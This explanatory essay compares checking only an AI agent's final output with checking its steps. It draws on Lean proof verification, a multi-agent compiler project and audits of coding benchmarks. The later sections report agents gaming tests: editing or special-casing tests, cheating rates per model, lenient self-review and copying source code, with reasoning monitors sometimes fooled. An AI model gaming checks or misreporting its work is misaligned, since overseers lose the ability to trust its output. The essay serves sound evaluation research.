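In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its response in the required format. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to check its work and try other approaches without being explicitly taught to do either.

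DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps and gave three reasons for abandoning the idea:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned judge of steps, getting high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the judge takes more computing power and complicates the process.

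These reasons contradict Lightman and colleagues less than they might seem to. DeepSeek found that a reward model trained on steps was good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues used theirs for. The third reason applies to learned judges in general, and DeepSeek also avoided using them to judge final answers on reasoning tasks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) accordingly proposes checking steps with programs instead of learned models.

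Outcome rewards worked for R1-Zero because programs could reliably check maths answers and run code against tests. DeepSeek acknowledges that good reward signals are much harder to find for open-ended writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

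Theory gives outcome training some support. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much harder it is to learn from a run's total reward than from a reward for every step. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the estimates along each recorded run add up, as nearly as possible, to the known total. When someone uses these estimates to predict the average reward of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing actions, the error is at most a constant times

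H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of recorded runs. C measures how poorly the recorded runs cover the situations and actions that the new policy will produce. |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails.

The bound grows as a power of the run's length. Researchers had feared it would grow exponentially, because they thought the data would have to cover whole trajectories and not just individual actions. Even so, if C stays the same and runs become ten times as long, keeping the same bound takes 1,000 times as many runs. The proof also assumes that the total score is the exact sum of the steps' true scores. If an agent does something harmful that does not lower its final score, this method cannot learn that the action was bad.

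### From training to accepting work

In training, step labels help a model learn which part of a failed solution to change. A developer deciding whether to accept a finished bug fix doesn't need most of that help, because the location of a fault matters only if the fix fails and goes back for repair. DeepSeek's worry about exploitation also matters less here, because a single acceptance decision doesn't train the model. However, an agent that keeps resubmitting until its work passes may still stumble on a flaw in the check.

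The experiments also score mistakes in a way that doesn't suit agents, which can often repair them. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect. In the login example, this rule would mark every step from the bad edit onwards as incorrect, including the repair. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct, so a later repair can't raise the score. Writing a line of algebra also changes nothing outside the page, so none of these experiments provides evidence about actions that can't be undone.

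DeepSeek's difficulty in judging single steps also applies to agents. It may be worse for them, since reading a file that turns out to be irrelevant could have been a waste of time or a sensible precaution. The finding that correct answers can rest on faulty reasoning applies to agents too, wherever somebody will rely on the reasoning.

Of these experiments, a brief trial by Uesato and colleagues comes closest to comparing step checks with final checks. When they used a reward model to choose among candidates after every step instead of among complete solutions, the final-answer error rose by one to two percentage points. That slightly favours waiting until the end, at least for short maths problems.

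### Writing down the acceptable routes

An evaluator can judge an agent's steps by specifying in advance which sequences are acceptable. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) represents each task as a deterministic finite automaton, a map of the states a task can be in and the tool calls that lead from one to another. If the agent makes a call that the map doesn't include for the current state, CORE records the call as harmful and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can continue with a valid call.

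For a farm robot that has to water a plant, the ideal path is to unlock the safety mechanism, move, scan, open the valve, water and log the result. CORE compares a run with the nearest ideal path by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If this edit distance is d and the two paths have lengths a and b, the path-correctness score is

1 − 2d/(a + b + d).

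Suppose the robot tries to water before opening the valve, then completes the six calls in order. Its path has seven calls and differs from the ideal path by one call, so it scores 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Four other scores measure the order of the calls, the share that were harmful, how early the harmful ones came, and how many calls the agent wasted.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight mostly small models in 14 simulated settings. On legal compliance tasks, every run ended in the correct state, but path correctness averaged only 0.41. In one task, the agent had to check whether the terms of service banned fraud and enforce the ban only if they did. It enforced the ban without checking, and the end state was correct only because the terms happened to include the ban. Michelakis and colleagues also describe a payment agent that transfers money wrongly and then reverses the transfer. The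 final balance is right, but a network failure between the transfer and the reversal would have left the money in the wrong place.

Low path scores don't always indicate danger, however. In web browsing tasks, agents also reached the correct end state every time but had a path score of 0.45. Michelakis and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to agents taking a roundabout route to the right page.

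The main objection to CORE is that such maps omit valid routes. A customer-service agent can often reach the same correct database entry in many ways, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defends grading the end state for this reason. *Beyond the Final Answer* favours assessing trajectories but calls it "prohibitively expensive" to write down every valid one. Omissions are especially serious in CORE, because it counts a harmless call as harmful if the map's writer forgot to include it.

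Michelakis and colleagues partly address this by generating extra reference paths, in which they delete each harmful call or replace it with a permitted read-only call. This raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.64 for web browsing and from 0.41 to 0.49 for legal compliance. The extra paths reduce the penalty for a small detour, but they can't supply a valid route that is missing from the map. Listing every acceptable route is feasible for a task like watering a plant with six tools, but not for fixing a login bug.

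### Checking only selected steps

A compromise is to keep the final check and add step checks only where they matter most. One such place is before an action that can't be undone, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to a customer. Another is just before submission, when nearly all the work can be inspected but has not yet taken effect. If a submitted code change goes straight into use, this is the last chance to stop a bad one.

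For the login bug, selective checking could mean checking only step 29, which deletes the database, and step 30, which submits the change. At 5 cents each, the two checks add 10 cents to the $5.50 cost of the run and final check. By the earlier formula, they pay for themselves if they raise the success rate from 80% to about 81.5%, not counting the value of a database they might save. Selective checks also leave the agent free to choose how it does the task.

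Somebody still has to choose the right steps to check. CORE distinguishes calls that read information from calls that change something, which is a starting point, since most reads do no harm. But a read can break a rule about access, as in the salary example. The commands for deleting a scratch database and a shared one may differ only in the database name. And a script that blocks "rm -rf" won't stop an agent from deleting the folder with a Python program.

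Checking only risky actions also does little about an early misunderstanding, which can affect dozens of harmless, reversible steps. Reviewing the run at the end of each stage could catch it sooner, and *DynSTEER* (2026) reports that this kind of review saved 17.74% of steps.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that there should be a final check. Whether it is enough for a given task depends on four questions:

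1. **How good is the final check?** If it often passes faulty work, a step check may be the only chance to catch the fault.
2. **Do agents recover from their own mistakes?** The more errors an agent repairs, the fewer remain for step checks to catch.
3. **What do step checks cost?** The price includes false alarms, which can push an agent off a route that would have worked, as well as money and delay.
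4. **What can a final check never see?** If an error or a broken rule leaves no trace in the artifact or the end state, improving the final check won't reveal it. Someone has to examine the run itself or accept the risk.

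## Results that can be checked cheaply: formal proofs and tested code

The case for checking only the finished result is clearest in mathematics. If a computer can check an agent's proof, nobody needs to know how the agent found it. The case is almost as strong for well-tested software, although a project to build a C compiler showed that agents can get stuck when they have only a single test at the end.

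### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps for people to check by hand, so they use software. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and share Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

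Formal proofs used to take people years to write. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Much of Lean consists of tools that help build proofs, for example by searching for algebraic steps that turn one side of an equation into the other. The tools must produce a complete proof in a simple internal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the tools "do not need to be trusted at all". A faulty tool can fail to find a proof or produce a bad one, but the kernel rejects bad proofs. The same applies to an AI agent that writes Lean code.

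A formal proof therefore works like the witness that a certifying algorithm supplies with its answer. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that, in principle, once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. Langley notes two practical exceptions. A proof about software needs a sensible structure because people may have to update it whenever the software changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

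A proof assistant's kernel checks every inference in a proof. This still counts as verifying only the final output, because the inferences are part of the finished proof. The agent may have abandoned a hundred approaches along the way, and the kernel can check the proof without any record of them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

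The people who develop Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to judge Lean code, especially code written by AI:

1. **The formal statement is the right one.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
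2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

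None of this required anyone to retrace the months of work with Claude. An expert guided the search throughout, so the case doesn't show that an agent can prove such a theorem alone, but the verdict did not depend on how good that guidance was.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how long some of the checks took. A checker called con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 hours of processor time. Both checks took little work compared with finding the proof.

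Some checkers stopped without accepting correct work. The checker lean4lean hit its time limit on five of the proof's 175,187 files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one of the constructions in the proof. Such failures take time to resolve but can't let a false theorem through, and here the checkers reported why they had stopped.

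The checks also don't explain why the hypothesis is true, so the Lean code is not yet a finished result for readers who want an explanation. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks, which found no errors, and began writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 assumptions it did not fully prove.

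### What people still have to read

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

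If a mistake made a formal statement impossible to prove, people would notice when nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier than intended is more dangerous, because an agent may prove the easier statement and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was relatively safe from this problem because its formal statement fits on one line. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to what Claude could prove.

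Other statements take far more reading to check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

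Sometimes the code proves less than the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, including 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

A written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. This doesn't make the formal theorem wrong, since Lean's kernel checked its proof, but anyone relying on the written proof has to check it separately.

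Someone must also check that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean lets authors declare new axioms or use the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any hidden in earlier results. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official copies, which rules out altered definitions.

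### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false theorem. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that passed both the official kernel and the nanoda checker. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

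In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel did not check one part of the proof, and a week-old version of nanoda checked that part but wrongly accepted it. Lean's developers released a kernel fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

Paulson (2026) argued from this case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers add little, and knew of none that had caught an error missed by a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them.

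Lean's developers have since added checkers with proofs about their own behavior. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that one of them, con-leche, never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. A bug in con-leche's compiler could still cause a wrong verdict, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language. Breitner (2026), con-leche's author, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

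All of these remedies strengthen the final check. None of them involves monitoring how an AI system searches for a proof.

### From proofs to tests

Lean can also check proofs about software, but such proofs have taken a lot of work to write. Langley cites the team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, who spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. AI could greatly reduce that work, but people would still need to write down exactly what the software should do and trust the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions.

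Most developers rely on tests instead of proofs. A proof can cover every possible input, but a test suite tries only the inputs somebody chose, so how far a final check can be trusted depends on the quality of the tests.

### A compiler built by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

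No agent supervised the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code in a container, a sealed-off environment, and chose its own next task. It claimed the task by adding a file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose a different one. When it finished, it merged its changes into the shared code, and a simple loop started a new session. Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design, but specified little about how to build the compiler.

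Carlini judged the compiler mainly by what it could do. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini used. It also built a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database programs SQLite and Redis and the game Doom. Real programs are demanding tests because they contain a lot of code written without the new compiler in mind.

Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. To improve it, Carlini watched for mistakes that the agents kept making and wrote tests to catch them. Carlini therefore did look at work in progress, but to find gaps in the tests rather than to approve individual steps.

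The tests also had to suit the agents. To avoid filling the model's context window, the tests printed only a few lines and put the details in a file that an agent could search. Agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect when its own change had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

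### When the whole result fails at once

The agents worked well in parallel while many separate tests were failing, because each could take a different one. They got stuck when they started to compile Linux, which amounts to one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. For example, halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at once. Some faults appeared only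 when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

This was still a check on the result, since it showed which files the compiler had translated badly without anyone examining the steps that led an agent to write the faulty code. Lightman and colleagues had said that step labels show where a mistake lies, and here a more detailed test of the output helped in much the same way. But the test depended on having GCC, and a team that builds a new kind of program has no established version to compare it with.

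Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini responded by adding automatic tests on every commit and enforcing them more strictly. Such a test checks the final output of a single session, but only an intermediate step of the two-week project. Unlike testing only the finished compiler, testing each commit links a failure to the change that caused it before other agents build on the faulty code.

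Cursor, by contrast, had relaxed its rule on commits. The approaches may have differed because Carlini had only 16 agents to delay, and they were working on a compiler, where a small error could affect every program it translated. Carlini ran no controlled comparison either, so the right frequency of tests remains uncertain.

### What the tests left unresolved

The finished compiler still has serious limitations. It can't produce code compact enough to start Linux on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs. Its attempt came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file that can run, still have bugs. It fails to build some projects, and the programs it does build run less efficiently than those GCC builds with all optimisations off.

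Testing whether Linux starts would not reveal the slow code or the help from GCC. Someone has to decide in advance that speed and independence from GCC matter, and then test for them.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features kept breaking things that already worked. Good tests can show an agent that it has broken something, but the agent may still be unable to fix it. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, also worries that programmers will see tests pass and release software they have never personally verified.

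### Properties of a sufficient final check

A final check can replace checks along the way only if it covers everything the user needs from the result. For someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a valid proof of the right statement is enough. But a compiler has to be correct, fast and maintainable, and passing correctness tests establishes only part of that.

The check also needs to take much less effort than doing the work or reading the record of the run. In both projects it did, partly because other people had already done much of the preparation. Alpöge's proof could use Mathlib's statement, and Carlini could use GCC and existing test suites. Even a formal check can require a lot of computing power, though. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one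 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

It must be hard for an agent to pass the check without doing what the user asked. Keeping the statement to be proved or the tests out of the agent's control helps, as does using several independent checkers.

If failed work goes back to the agent, the check should also give enough information to guide a repair. This matters more for cost than for safety. Linux failing to start is a good reason to reject a compiler, but it gave 16 agents too little information to fix one.

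Finally, the run must not touch anything outside its workspace. Carlini's agents had no internet access, and when one accidentally shut down the program that kept it running, it stopped only its own loop. Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sealed environment in case the code deleted files. For the login bug, the developer could give the agent its own copy of the database, so that deleting it at step 29 wouldn't affect anyone else's work.

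## When the final check gives the wrong verdict

Few final checks are as dependable as Lean's kernel. Most of them sometimes pass faulty work or reject good work, and when nobody looks at the steps, these errors directly affect which work the user accepts.

### How much faulty work gets through

Suppose a share p of an agent's runs is correct. The final check passes all of them, and it also passes a share m of the faulty runs. The faulty share of accepted work is then

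(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m).

If 100 runs produce 75 correct results (p = 0.75), the other 25 are faulty. The check passes all the correct results and five of the faulty ones (m = 0.2), so five of the 80 accepted results, or about 6%, are wrong.

The same check gives worse results on harder tasks, because fewer of the runs are correct to begin with.

| Correct runs | Faulty share of accepted work if m = 5% | If m = 20% | If m = 50% |
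|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 75% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 25% | 13% | 38% | 60% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

A company might test its check on easy tasks, find that 2% of accepted work is faulty, and then give the agent tasks on which it succeeds a quarter of the time. With no change to the check, 38% of accepted work would be faulty.

Running the agent again after each rejection doesn't make the result that eventually passes more reliable. If the attempts are independent, a result that passes on the fifth attempt is as likely to be faulty as one that passes on the first.

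False alarms slightly reduce the share of passing results that are correct. If the check rejects a share a of correct work, the p in the denominator becomes p(1 − a). False alarms also raise the average cost of a good result. In the earlier example, that cost was $6.88 for an agent that succeeded 80% of the time. If the check rejected a fifth of the agent's correct work, it would rise to $8.59.

### Code that passes its tests

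SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench that software engineers screened for bad tests. An agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) passes if it makes the tests for the original human fix succeed without breaking older tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run these software projects would accept such patches. In its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches without being told who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

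Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for this, but the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

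The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code, which are clearly missed errors. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Whether poor quality counts as a missed error depends on what the user wants. A messy patch that works may be fine for a one-off script, but not for a library that people will maintain for years.

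The study probably overstates the problem for current agents. The models it tested are more than a year old, and they couldn't revise their patches after a review, which human contributors usually do. The maintainers also had to work without the projects' automatic tests.

However, the reviewers found every fault by reading the finished patch, without seeing the agents' trajectories. The study therefore shows that tests alone are a weak final check, not that anyone needed to watch the agents work.

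### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite error in the same benchmark. It describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

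In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description did not name, so a working solution failed unless the agent happened to choose the same name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. One description included only a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three faults.

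OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500. METR looked for the same error by asking maintainers to review failed patches for 27 problems, and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. These results are compatible because METR did not select problems for repeated failure, and because a patch can fail a badly written test and also be wrong.

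The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tried could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over one that solves the problem without having seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

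OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. Many had overly strict tests, but some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in 4.1%. Both audits concentrated on tasks that looked suspicious, so they may have missed insufficient tests on tasks that every model passed.

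OpenAI says many of the tests are strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change and already knew what it would look like. A company that uses its existing tests to check an agent's work may have the same problem.

Graders for other kinds of work can also be too strict. On CORE-Bench, corrections and a change of harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 17% underestimate to the narrow range of answers the grader accepted. If that means percentage points, this explains about a third of the rise, and the other corrections and the new harness explain the rest.

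Anthropic also describes tasks in which METR asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that ignored the target did better than those that stopped at it and failed.

### Agents that exploit the tests

The errors described so far come from badly written or incomplete tests. An agent can also make a test pass without doing the work, which raises m in the formula. For example, it can edit the test or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

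In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this by changing tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test expected 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report a faulty test, so any run that passed had broken the rules.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. On puzzles with contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording of the instructions to 1% under the strictest.

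Newer models differ greatly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), seven models each made 120 attempts at small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions.

| Model | Attempts that cheated, out of 120 | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
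| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The cheating was partly due to the instructions, which told the agent to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and allowing the agent to leave the bad test failing, no model cheated in any of 280 attempts. A developer can easily add such a sentence, but it helps only if the specification is clear enough for the agent to notice that the test conflicts with it.

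*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of eight models on 20 tasks, likewise concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. It also found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what models can solve. If that is general, m rises as p falls, and the table of accepted work is too optimistic about hard tasks. But Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so it is unclear whether the pattern is general.

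Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers neither figure reliable.

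Developers can make tests harder to exploit by limiting agents' access to them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks and stopped one kind of cheating. A developer could also show the agent some tests and keep others for the final check.

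Sending failed work back to the agent can also increase cheating. Across the models in *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Model judges as final checkers

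When no program can test the result, a model often judges it instead. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) used three model judges to choose training examples for a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. One judge compared the agent's actions and answer with the task. Another wrote a list of criteria and passed any run that earned at least 80% of the points. The third checked whether the most informative screenshots supported the answer. With GPT-5 as the judge, the three checks together cost about 5 cents a run.

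The combined verdicts agreed with human ones 83.3% of the time. The judges' reported false positive rate was 16.7% and their false negative rate was 18.4%. By the usual definitions, these are the shares of faulty runs they passed and of correct runs they rejected. At these rates, about 6% of accepted runs would be faulty if 75% of all runs were correct, and about 65% would be faulty if 10% were correct.

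Awadallah and colleagues may have used different definitions, because under those definitions the three figures are consistent only if almost every run in the sample had failed. The 16.7% could instead be the share of accepted runs that were wrong, or about one in six.

These judges also had more to go on than a final output, because they saw the agent's actions and screenshots from along the way.

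Recent evidence on code is much worse for model judges. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models pairs of finished programs to review. Both programs in a pair came from the same agent attempting the same request, but only one passed a set of hidden tests. The models could write and run their own tests, and nearly always did.

Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The other three were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Depending on the reviewer, only 4–19% of pairs received the right verdict on both programs.

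By the formula, such a review barely reduces the share of faulty work. Suppose again that 75% of runs are correct, so a user who checks nothing gets 25% faulty work. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of wrong programs and rejected 8% of correct ones. Using it as the final check would reduce the faulty share to 22%. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of wrong programs but rejected 58% of correct ones, so the user would throw away more than half the good work, and 24% of what remained would still be faulty.

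The strict reviewers were less strict with their own work. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37–52% of wrong programs by other models. A company that wants a model to judge work should therefore probably not use the model that did it.

The experiment is a hard test because the agents that wrote the wrong programs had already missed the errors. That is realistic, though, since an agent normally submits only work it believes is finished. The hidden tests are a bigger concern. Models wrote the descriptions of the requests and checked them against the tests, but people have not yet reviewed those descriptions. If some tests are as narrow as those OpenAI found, some programs counted as wrong were right, and the reviewers did better than the reported figures.

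### Would an earlier check have helped?

Defenders of final-only checking can reply that a weak final check calls for a better final check. Much of this evidence supports them. A test that requires the name get_annotation would reject the same correct code if the harness ran it after every edit, and would do so more often. Accepting more answers fixed CORE-Bench's narrow grading. METR's maintainers found the faults in finished patches. And a model that can't tell whether a complete program is correct is unlikely to do better with a half-written one.

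Adding a step check reduces the number of faulty results accepted only if it catches errors that the final check would miss. In the example of 100 runs, 25 are faulty and the final check accepts five of those. If a step check leads the agent to repair ten faulty runs that the final check would have rejected anyway, five faulty results are still accepted, now among 90 accepted results. If the ten repaired runs include the five that the final check would have missed, no faulty results are accepted.

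A second final check helps only if it catches faulty runs that the first one misses. Two checks that each miss 20% of faulty runs will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, which cuts the faulty share of accepted work from 6% to about 1%. The second check is more likely to catch different faults if it uses different information. Someone who knows the project may bring more new information to a review of the finished code than the same model would by checking the work a dozen times along the way.

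Test gaming is the strongest reason to examine the run itself. Ozer and Nti recorded 467 cheating attempts. Model judges read the agents' reasoning and found that in 97% of the attempts the agent had recognised that the test conflicted with the instructions. The agents explained this conflict clearly in only 30% of their closing messages, so reading the reasoning could have revealed a problem that the message usually didn't make clear.

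But the judges read only attempts that had cheated, so nobody knows how often they would have accused an honest agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, model monitors that read the full record caught 86–89% of cheating on programming puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that it was keeping the software compatible with older versions, although the task was to replace the old behaviour. The same plausible explanation can mislead a checker whether it reads the steps or only the result.

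A better final check can also catch a good deal of gaming. Restoring the original tests before the final check undoes any edits the agent made to them, and someone reading the code may notice a line written for one particular test. Copying is harder to catch this way, because a copied program can pass every test of what it does. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When they had internet access, a panel of nine model judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because those models had looked up the source code.

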